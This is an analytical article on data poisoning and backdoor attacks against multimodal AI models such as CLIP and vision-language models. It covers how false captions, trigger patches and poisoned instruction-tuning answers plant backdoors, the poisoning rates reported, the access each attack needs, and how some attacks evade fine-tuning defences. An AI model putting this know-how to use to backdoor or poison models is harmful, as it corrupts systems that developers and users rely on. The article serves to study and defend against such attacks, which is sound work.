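# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on multimodal model training, and the access they require

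## How multimodal models are trained and where an attacker can intervene

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a small image patch, a word or a particular kind of object. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces poisoning back to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms, and backdoor poisoning to a 2017 attack on image classifiers.

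A multimodal model combines text with images, sound, video or robot actions. Security research on these models focuses mostly on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) catalogues the experiments of 65 works in detail, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio. Only 11 of the 65 concern attacks on training; the rest attack models already running. Most of the evidence on multimodal poisoning therefore comes from systems that join images to text, and the way developers train those systems determines where an attacker can intervene.

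### From web pages to a deployed model

Training usually starts with images and their captions, which developers scrape from the web. Conceptual Captions, a relatively small dataset that researchers often use, holds 3 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, observe that the scraped data reaches the learning algorithm without any human review. Developers run automatic filters, for instance to remove duplicate images, but they designed those filters to catch obvious noise, and Carlini and Terzis warn against mistaking them for a security mechanism.

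Developers then use the filtered pairs to train a contrastive model, the best known of which is OpenAI's CLIP. The model has an image encoder *f* and a text encoder *g*, which turn their inputs into vectors in the same space. For each image *a*, training raises the similarity of *f*(*a*) and *g*(*b*) when *b* is the caption that came with the image, and lowers it when *b* is any other caption. Training treats the caption that came with an image as correct without checking whether it is true. The finished model can label a new photograph by comparing its vector with those of several candidate descriptions, which researchers call zero-shot classification. Developers can also build on the image encoder alone.

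That second use leads to the vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Its developers attach a vision encoder to a language model through a small network called the connector (or projector). *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. The encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and produces one vector per patch. The connector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into a single vector and maps it into the space in which the language model represents words. An image of 560 by 560 pixels becomes 1,600 patch vectors, which the connector reduces to 400. These go into the language model's context alongside the user's question.

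A new connector needs its own training. *V-GIFT* (2026), a paper on visual instruction tuning, describes the common procedure: the developer freezes the vision encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and trains the connector on image-caption pairs until the language model can interpret the image vectors. Even this preparatory step can require a lot of data. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that accepts several kinds of input, it used about 9.35 million samples, including captions, scanned documents and screenshots of software.

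Instruction tuning comes next. Here each example consists of an image, a request and a good answer, and training raises the probability that the model writes that answer:

P(y | v, x; ψ) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | v, x, y₀ … yᵢ₋₁; ψ)

In this expression, *v* stands for the image vectors, *x* for the request, *y* for the answer and *ψ* for the language model's parameters. The product runs over the tokens (roughly, word pieces) of the answer. The model never has to predict the image vectors, so the answer text supplies the whole training signal. Someone who can write *y* for a given kind of image therefore controls what the model is trained to say about such images.

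Developers differ on which parameters to update at this stage. Shapourian and colleagues describe a general recipe that updates all parameters, whereas V-GIFT describes LLaVA, an influential open model, as tuning only the connector and the language model. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder first goes through CLIP-style pretraining, and then the encoder, connector and language model train together. A poisoned example can only change parameters that the stage updates, so a false answer in LLaVA's tuning data can corrupt the language model but leaves the vision encoder unchanged.

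Many developers finish training with preference tuning. In the version Vassilev and colleagues outline for language models, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model towards answers the second model scores higher. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the order for one widely used model family: supervised fine-tuning, then imitation of a stronger model using only text data, then reinforcement learning, partly to match human preferences.

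These late stages can use very little data. *LoopVL* (2026), another vision-language model, used 16.81 billion tokens from four named datasets for fine-tuning and 6 million for reinforcement learning. An attacker would have to write about 168 million tokens to supply one percent of the fine-tuning data, but only 60,000, less than a short novel, to supply one percent of the reinforcement-learning data. However, the smaller dataset is also much easier for the developer to inspect.

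After deployment, the parameters stay fixed while users send in images and questions. By then, several organisations may have contributed to the model. ZAYA1-VL-8B took its vision encoder design from Qwen2.5-VL, and Shapourian and colleagues report that most developers start from a pretrained encoder. A fault in a popular encoder could therefore spread to many products. Some developers now include images in the language model's own pretraining instead of adding an encoder later. This merges training stages, but developers still have to obtain the data.

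### Two definitions

Let *X* be the clean training data and *T* the training algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns parameters *θ*. Carlini and Terzis define poisoning as the addition of a set of malicious examples *P*, so that the victim obtains

θ′ = T(X ∪ P)

in place of T(X). The attacker chooses *P*, and the victim does the rest by training as usual.

An inference-time perturbation is a change to the input of a model whose training is over. Jain and colleagues write it as

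y_adv = F(x + δ; θ), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

where *F* is the model, *x* the original input, *δ* the change and *ε* a limit on its size. The subscript *p* says how to measure size. With p = ∞ the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter the whole image by a little. With p = 0 it applies to the number of altered values, which allows a conspicuous change in one small spot. The bound is a convention for keeping the change hard to see, and plenty of attacks on deployed models ignore it, for example by writing instructions into an image in plain letters.

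The position of the attacker's variable in each formula shows what access the attack needs. *P* appears only inside the training procedure *T*. If the attacker cannot get anything into the training data, *P* is empty and the victim computes T(X), as it would without an attack. In the second formula, the perturbation *δ* enters after *T* has finished, when *X* affects the model only through its fixed parameters. This attack therefore requires no influence over training, but it does require influence over the inputs the model receives in use.

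The two attackers also face different search problems. Suppose both want the output *y\** on some image *x*, and let *L* measure the distance between the model's output and *y\**:

perturbation: choose δ to minimise L(F(x + δ; θ), y\*)

poisoning: choose P to minimise L(F(x; T(X ∪ P)), y\*)

An attacker choosing *δ* can repeatedly test and revise a change against the same fixed model, whereas the expression for an attacker choosing *P* includes a whole training run. Vassilev and colleagues note that attempts to solve such problems directly may require full knowledge of the model and the training data. In practice, poisoners often don't try to solve them. Carlini and Terzis, for example, simply pair images with false captions and rely on ordinary training to make the model learn those pairings.

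The attacks also differ in timing, because a poisoner has to commit to the poisoned data before the victim trains the model. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explicitly assumes that the attacker can change nothing after releasing the data, and that the victim is then free to choose the learning method. But successful poisoning alters the model for everyone who uses it, while a perturbation affects only the inputs that carry it. Which attack is more practical depends on what a given attacker can access.

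Many deployed systems fetch documents or web pages and feed them to the model along with the user's question. Planting text in those pages does not change the model's parameters, so it belongs with the attacks on deployed models, even though it resembles data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as control of a resource at run time.

### What the attacker wants, and how to measure success

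The narrowest goal is targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants the model to give the wrong output *y′* for one particular input *x′* and work normally on all others. For example, the attacker might want the model to label one photograph of a person with another name.

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), a backdoored model assigns the attacker's class *t* to any input with the trigger, whatever else the input shows, and the correct class to any clean input. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require the attacker to control both training and test data, since someone has to put the trigger into the input later. The need to control test data holds for an artificial patch, but less so for an ordinary object or word, because users will eventually supply that trigger themselves.

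Indiscriminate poisoning, also known as availability poisoning, aims to make the model bad at everything. It is the easiest kind to notice because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, a developer who tests the model on standard benchmarks will see the scores fall, whereas a good backdoor doesn't lower them. Intermediate attacks target a whole subpopulation, such as every picture of one politician, without adding a trigger.

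Researchers describe most experiments with three numbers: the poisoning rate, the accuracy on clean inputs, and the attack success rate. In an invented example, a developer trains an image classifier on 1,000,000 captioned images, of which an attacker supplied 200, so the poisoning rate is 0.02%. The model classifies 700 of 1,000 ordinary test images correctly, an accuracy of 70.0% on clean inputs. An otherwise identical model trained without the poisoned examples gets 703 right. The attacker's trigger is a patch meant to make the model label an image "bus". Researchers paste the patch onto 500 test images, none of which shows a bus, and the poisoned model labels 410 of them "bus", an attack success rate of 82%. The unpoisoned model labels only 2 of the same 500 images "bus", so ordinary error explains almost none of the effect.

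Any report of a backdoor should give the model's accuracy on clean inputs alongside the attack's success rate, because a large drop in clean accuracy would reveal that something was wrong. Developers would be unlikely to worry about a drop of 0.3 percentage points, but in their own tests they would notice an attack that succeeded 82% of the time and cut clean accuracy to 40%.

Success rates are not always comparable. Targeted poisoning aims to make a model get one particular input wrong, so Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the share that did. A 40% success rate on this measure means the attack worked in 40% of training runs. Against a single commercial model that is trained once, the attack either works or fails.

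The denominator of a poisoning rate needs a similar check. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) divides the number of poisoned examples by the size of the original pretraining set and allows the attacker up to 0.5%. In a pipeline with many datasets, the choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. For example, a mixture from the LLaVA project, one of LoopVL's four fine-tuning sources, supplies 0.55 billion of the stage's 16.81 billion tokens. If an attacker had written 1% of that mixture, they would have poisoned about 0.03% of the fine-tuning stage.

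### Four meanings of "access to training data"

Discussions of poisoning often say that the attacker needs access to the training data. The phrase covers at least four different powers.

| Access | What the attacker can do | In the notation above |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Inspect or copy the examples | Knows some or all of X |
| Adding | Contribute new examples | Chooses P in T(X ∪ P) |
| Altering | Change images, captions or answers already in the set | Turns (x, y) into (x + δ, y) or (x, y′) |
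| Controlling the run | Choose the code, the training objective or the parameters | Replaces T, or edits θ directly |

A poisoner needs write access to the training data, meaning the ability to either add or alter examples, but does not need read access. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the architecture, the parameters or the existing training set and can only add a small number of examples. The paper treats an insider who can change the model directly as a much stronger assumption.

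Two recent surveys are ambiguous about the kind of access an attacker needs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says that poisoning assumes attacker access to the training set, and *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) says that attacks on training typically require access to the training data. Both are right if they mean write access, but the 2017 attacker is a counterexample if they mean read access. A company can keep its dataset secret and still train on a web page that an outsider wrote.

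Altering existing training data can require far more access than adding new data. Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks assumes an attacker who can perturb any image in the training set, which is realistic for whoever publishes the dataset and for hardly anyone else. The perturbed image is again x + δ, but here the change goes into the training data and is meant to alter the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues also list a "label limit" among attacker capabilities, for cases where the attacker provides an example and someone else labels it. Web-scraped captions impose no such limit, since the person who posts an image usually writes its caption too. When paid annotators supply the labels, the attacker controls only the image.

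Control of the training run is the strongest power in the table, and papers on vision-language backdoors sometimes assume it with little comment. One such attack, VLOOD, relies on new loss functions, which an attacker cannot introduce by posting images online. It fits an attacker who trains a model and then gives it to others. Ye and colleagues describe VLOOD as realistic because the attacker never sees the original training data, but considering data access alone makes the attack look much easier than it is.

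### Knowledge of the model

What the attacker knows about the model is separate from what the attacker can change. Researchers grade this knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Ye and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has the parameters, the architecture and the gradients (which show how a small change to the input would change the output). Their grey-box attacker knows part of this, such as the architecture, and their black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Other researchers define grey-box differently. Li and colleagues, for example, count knowledge of the training data as grey-box. Jain and colleagues classify knowledge independently of the attacker's goal, and by their count 36 of the 65 works assume black-box conditions, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 a mixture.

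These grades were made for attacks on finished models and do not fit poisoning well. When the poisoner commits to *P*, the parameters θ′ do not yet exist, so no outsider can know them or query the model. A white-box poisoner can know at most the architecture, the starting parameters, the training algorithm and perhaps the clean data.

An attacker can know a model without having write access to its training data, or the reverse. Someone who downloads an open model has white-box knowledge of it and can use that to compute perturbations, but cannot poison a training run that has already finished. The 2017 attacker can write to the training data but has no knowledge of the model. Partial knowledge is common with multimodal models. Many developers reuse public vision encoders, so an outsider may know every parameter of the encoder but nothing about the language model connected to it or the data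 used to tune the two together.

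## How false captions change a model that matches images with text

The simplest way to poison a contrastive model is to add images with false captions to its training data. This works because of the contrastive loss, which training minimises.

### The contrastive loss and one step by hand

Training handles the data in batches. Let sᵢⱼ = f(aᵢ) · g(bⱼ) be the similarity between image *i* and caption *j* in a batch, where *f* and *g* are the image and text encoders. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLIP* (one of two attacks with that name), write the contrastive loss as

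L = − Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

The fraction is the model's probability that caption *i*, out of all the captions in the batch, is the match for image *i*. The temperature *τ* sets how strongly differences in similarity affect that probability. Training also runs the same comparison in the other direction, from each caption to all the images (Yang, He and colleagues, 2022, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*). A batch of *N* pairs contains *N* matches and N² − N mismatches.

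Suppose an attacker has posted a photograph of a dog with the caption "a photo of a basketball". Another pair in the same batch happens to have the caption "a dog on a lawn", which would suit the attacker's photograph. The temperature is 0.1, and the photograph's similarity is 0.3 to the true caption and 0.1 to the false one. If the batch held only these two captions, the model would give the false caption a probability of

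e^(0.1/0.1) / (e^(0.3/0.1) + e^(0.1/0.1)) = 2.7 / (20.1 + 2.7) ≈ 12%

The loss on this photograph is −log 0.12, or about 2.1. Its slope is about −8.8 with respect to the false caption's similarity and +8.8 with respect to the true caption's, so training pushes the false caption's similarity up and the true caption's down equally hard. The true caption counts as a mismatch because it was paired with a different image.

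Suppose several such steps lift the false similarity to 0.5 and, for simplicity, leave the true one at 0.3. The false caption now gets

e^(0.5/0.1) / (e^(0.3/0.1) + e^(0.5/0.1)) = 148.4 / (20.1 + 148.4) ≈ 88%

The loss has fallen to about 0.13 and the slope to about −1.2, so the pair has little further influence on the model. In a real batch, the pair would keep influencing the model for longer. In a batch of 1,024, if the other 1,022 captions had a similarity of 0 to the photograph, each would add 1 to the denominator, and the same change would raise the false caption's probability to only about 12%.

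A zero-shot classifier applies the same formula to a new image, using descriptions of the candidate classes instead of the batch's captions. Once training has raised the photograph's similarity to captions about basketballs, the classifier will tend to label it "basketball".

### From one target image to a trigger

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study this kind of attack on models trained with images and captions. In the targeted version, the attacker picks an image *x′* and a false label *y′*, then collects a "caption set" of texts that mention the label. The poison consists of the one image paired with each of the captions:

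P = {(x′, c) : c ∈ caption set}

Carlini and Terzis built caption sets in two ways. The first was to search the training set for captions containing the label word. Some of these fitted badly, such as one describing a basketball hoop on the side of a house instead of a basketball, but most were good enough for the attack to work. This search requires read access to the training set, although an attacker without it could presumably find captions about basketballs elsewhere. The second way was to use the 80 standard phrases from which CLIP builds its zero-shot classifiers, such as "a toy basketball", which assumes the attacker knows how the victim will query the model.

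The captions have to vary because a contrastive model has two encoders, and training can reduce the loss on a false pair by changing either. It can move the image's vector towards the caption's, which is what the attacker wants, or move the caption's vector towards the image's. In the second case the model would misplace one sentence about basketballs and still recognise the dog. Carlini and Terzis argue that if the captions vary, training will mostly move the image's vector, because that is easier than moving the vectors of many different sentences. They add that the difficulty of targeting the image encoder disappears if the attacker does not mind which encoder goes wrong.

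Turning this into a backdoor takes one change. In place of a single target image, the attacker uses many different images *xᵢ* and puts the same small patch, written *bd*, on each:

P = {(xᵢ ⊕ bd, c) : c ∈ caption set}

Because the images now share only the patch and the captions share only the label, the patch becomes the most reliable sign of a caption about the label. The image encoder therefore learns to place any image with the patch near those captions. For the backdoor experiments, Carlini and Terzis took captions only from the training data and did not assume that an attacker would know the 80 phrases.

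### What Carlini and Terzis measured

Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models from scratch on two sets of captioned web images, the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions and a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC. Each model used CLIP's default ResNet-50 image encoder and trained for 30 passes through the data. For the targeted attack, they chose images at random, chose classes at random from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard labelled image collection, and added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs.

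Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million made the zero-shot classifier give the target image the attacker's label about 40% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess. On the larger dataset, 15 poisoned pairs in 15 million succeeded about 20% of the time. Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison, which is generous, since the attack used five times as many poisoned pairs and worked half as often. But if each figure comes from 32 independent models, its standard error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the true gap between the success rates could be much smaller.

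The backdoor's trigger was a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels on images of 224 by 224, about half a percent of the area. Each model could hold only one backdoor, so every setting needed its own 32 models, and the whole experiment took about 10,000 GPU-hours. When 0.01% of the training pairs were poisoned, or 300 in 3 million, the attack success rate against zero-shot classifiers was about 50%. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images.

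One of the poisoning rates printed in Carlini and Terzis's paper is probably wrong. The text lists the three backdoor rates as 0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%, while the graph's caption gives a range of 150 to 1,500 poisoned examples. The upper figures match, since 0.05% of 3 million is 1,500, but 0.0005% of 3 million is 15, and 150 would be 0.005%. The web version of the paper also has 0.0005%, so the most likely explanation is a typo in the original. Quoting 0.0005% as a tested backdoor rate therefore probably understates the amount of poisoned data by a factor of ten.

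### How patch, model and dataset size affect the backdoor

Measuring success rates precisely for every variation would have taken too many resources, so Carlini and Terzis switched to the backdoor z-score. It compares the average similarity between two random images that both have the patch with the average similarity between two ordinary images. In one model poisoned at 0.01%, ordinary pairs had a similarity of about 0.1 and pairs with the patch had 0.78, a gap of about five standard deviations. (The printed formula divides by the variance, but the reported scores make sense only with the standard deviation.) The score shows that the patch dominates the image vector, but it does not directly show that a classifier will choose the attacker's label. Each of the results below comes from eight models.

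With only 75 poisoned pairs, a 2-by-2-pixel patch had no effect, while a 4-by-4 patch began to work. The score kept rising up to 16 by 16 pixels, but larger patches brought no clear gain. With the same number of poisoned pairs, the score was 2.5 when the patch always appeared in the same corner and close to zero when it appeared in random places. Above about 300 pairs, however, models that had seen the patch in random places learned it much more strongly and recognised it anywhere in a new image. Apparently a randomly placed patch is harder to learn at first, but the model then learns the pattern independently of its position.

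Larger models were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters. On a model with 5 million, the score was 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and at about 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. These models are very small by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger ones to be safer.

The dataset-size results matter most for judging whether the attack is practical, because they bear on whether an attacker needs to poison a certain *share* of the data or a certain *number* of examples. Carlini and Terzis could not afford larger datasets, so they shrank the one they had, from 3 million pairs down to 50,000. With 300 poisoned pairs, the score stayed almost constant as the poisoning rate varied from 0.01% to 0.6%. With 75, it held until the dataset reached a million pairs, then fell at two and three million. A fixed number of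 poisoned pairs therefore loses its effect eventually, at a dataset size that depends on the number.

How far this extends is unknown. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million pairs, over 100 times as many as the largest dataset in this test. At that scale, an attacker would need to supply 300 pairs (0.000075% of the data) if the required number stayed the same, or 40,000 if the required rate stayed at 0.01%. The fall in the 75-pair curve suggests that 300 would be too few, but the experiment does not show how many more the attacker would need.

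### Why so little poison is enough

Carlini and Terzis compare their attack, which poisons 0.01% of the training data, with earlier backdoor attacks on supervised classifiers, which needed about 1%. The earlier attacks were clean-label, meaning that the label of each poisoned image looks correct to a person. Their designers accepted this restriction because people usually check the labels in a supervised dataset. Nobody checks the captions in a web scrape, so the attacker can write the false association into the caption. Much of the hundredfold difference may therefore come from the attacker's freedom to write false captions, and less from a special weakness of contrastive learning.

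For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis cite a poisoning rate of 0.1% for an earlier attack on semi-supervised learning, in which the attacker contributes unlabeled images, and 0.0001% for their own attack with captions.

Carlini and Terzis also point to overfitting. Contrastive models fit their training examples much better than new ones, more so than supervised classifiers do, and a model that memorises its training pairs will also memorise false ones. Over 30 passes through the data, three poisoned pairs appear 90 times in total. The clean data probably does little to counteract them. The target image came from a validation set, so it is unlikely to have appeared in training with a true caption, and few ordinary photographs have a checkerboard in the corner.

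*Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents CorruptEncoder, an attack mainly on encoders that train on images alone, without captions. Such an encoder learns by taking two random crops of one image and making their vectors similar. The attacker has no label to falsify, so each poisoned image contains both an object of the target class and the trigger, set apart from each other. When one crop contains the object and the other contains the trigger, training makes their vectors similar. With 650 poisoned images, 0.5% of the data, the attack succeeded 72% to 96% of the time on four classification tasks, compared with 44% to 77% for the best earlier attack. When Zhang and colleagues turned off random cropping, success fell from 90% to 2% on one of the tasks, which supports their explanation, but the encoder's accuracy on clean images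 also fell by about half.

For models that use captions, Zhang and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 0.1%, reasoning that an attacker who can exploit both images and text has an easier job. But their dataset for those models was larger, and 0.1% of it was 500 pairs. Although the rate was one-fifth of that used for models without captions, the number of poisoned examples was only about a quarter lower, so this comparison is weak evidence that captions make poisoning easier.

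### Why a linear probe can escape a backdoor

Developers who use only the image encoder often keep it fixed and train a simple classifier, a linear probe, on the vectors it produces for their own labelled images. Carlini and Terzis found that in the targeted attack, the linear probe failed exactly when the zero-shot classifier did. The backdoor, however, could work on the zero-shot classifier without affecting the probe. They left the reason for future work.

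The two classifiers use different reference points. For an image *x*, they choose the class *k* with the highest score:

zero-shot: f(x) · g(tₖ)

linear probe: f(x) · wₖ + cₖ

Here *tₖ* is a description of the class, and *wₖ* and *cₖ* are numbers the probe learns from real, labelled images. The poison moves images with the trigger towards the text vector g(tₖ). This affects the probe only if real images of the class lie in the same direction.

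Images of a class usually lie near the word for it, because clean training pairs have placed images of dogs, for example, near the word "dog". But if a class hardly appears in the training data, such as the lorikeet, a kind of parrot, the model may never have learned to connect the word with the bird. The attacker can still move images with the trigger close to the word "lorikeet", and a zero-shot classifier would then make the intended mistake. The probe will probably give the triggered image another label, because it learned the class from photographs of lorikeets, whose vectors lie somewhere else.

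Results from Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. They repeated Carlini and Terzis's attack on CLIP models trained with half a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, and tested linear classifiers. The attack succeeded 94% of the time for the target class "street sign" and 96% for "ski mask", but almost never for two dog breeds, Rottweiler and Komondor, or for the lorikeet. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the small number of training pairs about those three classes.

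Their own attack adds the missing link between the class name and real pictures of the class. Half of its poisoned pairs join the trigger to the class name, and the other half join the class name to those pictures. With the same total number of pairs, the success rate rose from about 0 to 57% for the Rottweiler, 61% for the Komondor and 89% for the lorikeet. This improvement is good evidence that the original attack failed because it lacked this link.

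The explanation is incomplete, though. Zhang and colleagues did not report zero-shot results for the same encoders, so they did not reproduce the gap. If rare classes fully explained the gap, we would also expect one in the targeted attack, but Carlini and Terzis drew classes for that attack at random from ImageNet and found none.

### Poisoning either encoder

Carlini and Terzis confirmed that an attacker could poison the text encoder too, but they studied the image encoder. Yang and colleagues compared the two encoders in image search, where a user types a description and the system returns the images whose vectors are closest to the description's. They assumed an attacker who can add a few training examples but doesn't know the model's architecture or control its training. Unlike Carlini and Terzis, they started with OpenAI's trained CLIP model and poisoned the data used to fine-tune it.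 Fine-tuning takes much less computation than training from scratch and is closer to what many developers do.

The study's simplest attack paired captions about sheep with a single picture of an aeroplane. It used 125 false pairs, 0.08% of a dataset combining the Flickr30k and PASCAL collections. After training, the aeroplane appeared among the first ten results for 97% of new captions about sheep, compared with 3% for random captions. A similar attack on COCO, another captioned dataset, paired captions about boats with a picture of a dog. At a poisoning rate of 0.24%, the dog appeared among the first ten results for 78% of new boat captions, compared with 4% for random captions. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before.

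A harder version connected a whole class of captions with a whole class of images. Yang and colleagues tested it on captions and images that were not in the training data, then repeated it with one or both encoders frozen. The table gives the share of searches that returned an image of the wrong class among the first ten results, and the average position of the first such image.

| Encoders that fine-tuning could change | Sheep to aeroplane: in first ten | Average position | Boat to dog: in first ten | Average position |
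|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 94% | 2.2 | 52% | 15.3 |
| Image only | 92% | 3.0 | 46% | 17.6 |
| Text only | 91% | 3.5 | 50% | 23.2 |
| Neither | 3% | 47.9 | 14% | 126.7 |

Either encoder alone can learn most of the false association. If a developer froze the image encoder to protect it, the search engine would still return aeroplanes for sheep, because the text encoder would change instead. Yang and colleagues also found that changing the text encoder put wrong images in first place more often, while changing the image encoder raised their average position. Those differences are small compared with the difference between freezing one encoder and freezing both.

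In Yang and colleagues' experiments, when both encoders could change, the image vectors differed more from a clean model's than the text vectors did. This fits Carlini and Terzis's argument that false pairs tend to change the image encoder, although Yang and colleagues' attack varied the images as well as the captions.

Yang and colleagues tried every combination of the 20 PASCAL classes and found that "person" was the hardest target. Many images with other labels also show people (a picture of a chair may have someone sitting in it), so the training data contained far more correct pairs about people than the labels suggested. Zhang and colleagues found that *rare* classes were the hardest targets. The two findings are compatible because Yang and colleagues' attacker has to overcome correct pairs about the target class, whereas Zhang and colleagues' trigger, which is aimed at a linear probe,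 relies on correct pairs to connect the class name with real images.

### Two attacks named BadCLIP

False captions and a fixed patch are easy to produce, but developers can often remove the resulting backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data. Liang and colleagues designed their BadCLIP attack to survive this. They start with a clean CLIP model and compute a patch that already moves images some way towards the target class, such as "banana". The patch's effect is meant to resemble the text of the class, so that training has to change the parameters only slightly and leaves less for a detector to find. They also want images with the patch to resemble real pictures of bananas, so that later fine-tuning on correctly captioned bananas conflicts less with the backdoor. They report that the attack's success rate against defences based on fine-tuning is 45.3 percentage points higher than that of the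 leading alternatives.

The second of these aims is to connect the trigger directly to real images of the class. Carlini and Terzis's poison lacked this connection against linear probes, so adding it might also help attacks on those probes.

A computed patch makes the poison's effect harder to measure, however. Liang and colleagues describe their ideal case as a patch that misleads the original model without any change to its parameters. Such a patch would be an inference-time perturbation and would require no poisoning. Measuring the poison's contribution therefore requires testing the same patch on both the clean and poisoned models and comparing the success rates.

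Liang and colleagues assume much more access than Carlini and Terzis do. In their main scenario, the attacker knows the model's parameters, has the pretraining data, controls the fine-tuning and then publishes the resulting model for others to download. They say the method would also work as pure data poisoning, since it keeps CLIP's standard training procedure and a victim could train on the poisoned dataset without the attacker's help. The attacker would still need a CLIP model to compute the patch, though a public one might do.

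The other *BadCLIP* paper (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) attacks prompt learning instead of poisoning a dataset. Prompt learning adapts CLIP to a new task with little training. A developer normally describes a class with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with vectors and tunes them on a few labelled images, leaving CLIP's own parameters unchanged. In the paper's scenario, a customer buys this service from a malicious provider.

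The provider supplies a small network that generates prompt vectors from each image. The trigger is a faint pattern of noise added to the whole image, with a limit on how much any pixel can change. The provider trains the network and the trigger together on 16 images per class, using one loss that rewards the target label when the trigger is present and another that rewards the correct label when it is absent. The trigger changes the image vector directly and the text vectors through the generated prompts, so the image and text vectors can move towards each other.

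Over 11 datasets, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on average for classes in the provider's training data and 99.0% for classes outside it. Accuracy on clean images was 79.6% for classes in the training data, against 80.5% for CoCoOp, a comparable method without a backdoor. The gap was much larger for unfamiliar classes in a dataset of pet breeds, where accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for CoCoOp, so a customer who tested those classes could have noticed a problem.

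Two attacks with the same name and similar success rates can therefore require very different positions:

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker must know or have | Control of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Images with false captions | Suitable captions | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Mismatched pairs for fine-tuning | Captions and images of the chosen classes | None |
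| Zhang and colleagues | Trigger images, plus pictures of the target class | A few pictures of the target class | None |
| Liang and colleagues | A backdoored CLIP model, or a poisoned dataset | A CLIP model's parameters and data like its pretraining data | Full in the main scenario, none if the victim trains on the dataset |
| Bai and colleagues | A prompt-generating network for a frozen CLIP | CLIP's parameters and 16 images per class | Full control of prompt learning |

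Only the attackers in the first three rows could work entirely from outside, for example by posting images or buying expired web domains that a dataset still links to.

### Work since 2025

Later research has reported success rates above Carlini and Terzis's 50%. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), by Huang, Erfani and colleagues, describes success rates at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as almost perfect. *CleanCLIP* (2023) found that Carlini and Terzis's approach works equally well with other triggers, including a faint overlay and a slight warping of the image. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) presents poisoning and backdoor attacks on CLIP pretraining that work through the captions.

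Huang and colleagues also found an apparently unintentional backdoor in the original Conceptual Captions data. A popular open model released by the OpenCLIP project had learned it. This is some of the best evidence that the mechanism operates outside deliberate experiments. A contrastive model can learn an accidental association between a visual pattern and a caption in the same way as a planted one.

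Several newer attacks aim to make backdoors harder to remove rather than to reduce the amount of poison. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports near-perfect success across five model architectures and 19 defences, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%. That is 30 times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's main backdoor result, and would mean 9,000 poisoned pairs in a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions. The method also constrains how the parameters change during training, which someone who only posts images online cannot do. According to *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a 2026 attack called Dormant Backdoor plants a hidden backdoor in the model itself, and a later developer's fine-tuning activates it.

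Surveys tend to group attackers who manipulate pretraining data with attackers who manipulate updates to the model, as Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) do in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*. A high success rate for the second group is weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve with false captions alone.

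## How poisoned fine-tuning data plants a trigger in models that write about images

A vision-language model answers in words, so an attacker can choose from many more outcomes than with a contrastive model, where false captions change an image's placement. The attacker can make the model add a web address to the end of a caption, describe a red traffic light as green, or give the same wrong word in reply to every question. Poisoned examples can also teach the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Instruction tuning makes these attacks fairly direct because the attacker writes some of the answers the model learns from.

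The rest of the text is harder to get right, because a user will notice a caption that turns into nonsense or ignores the picture. Most attackers therefore want the model to describe the image as usual and add or change only a few words.

### The clean term and the poisoned term

Suppose an attacker supplied a fraction *r* of the fine-tuning examples. Ordinary training then minimises

L = (1 − r) · avg_clean[ −log P(y | v, x) ] + r · avg_poison[ −log P(y\* | v′, x) ]

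As before, *v* stands for the image vectors, *x* for the request and *y* for the correct answer. The vectors *v′* come from an image with the trigger, and *y\** is the answer the attacker wrote for it. The clean term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images and trains it to leave the attacker's text out of those answers, while the poisoned term trains it to write that text when the trigger is present. Most of *y\** is usually a correct description of the image, so the poisoned term also trains the model to describe the image accurately.

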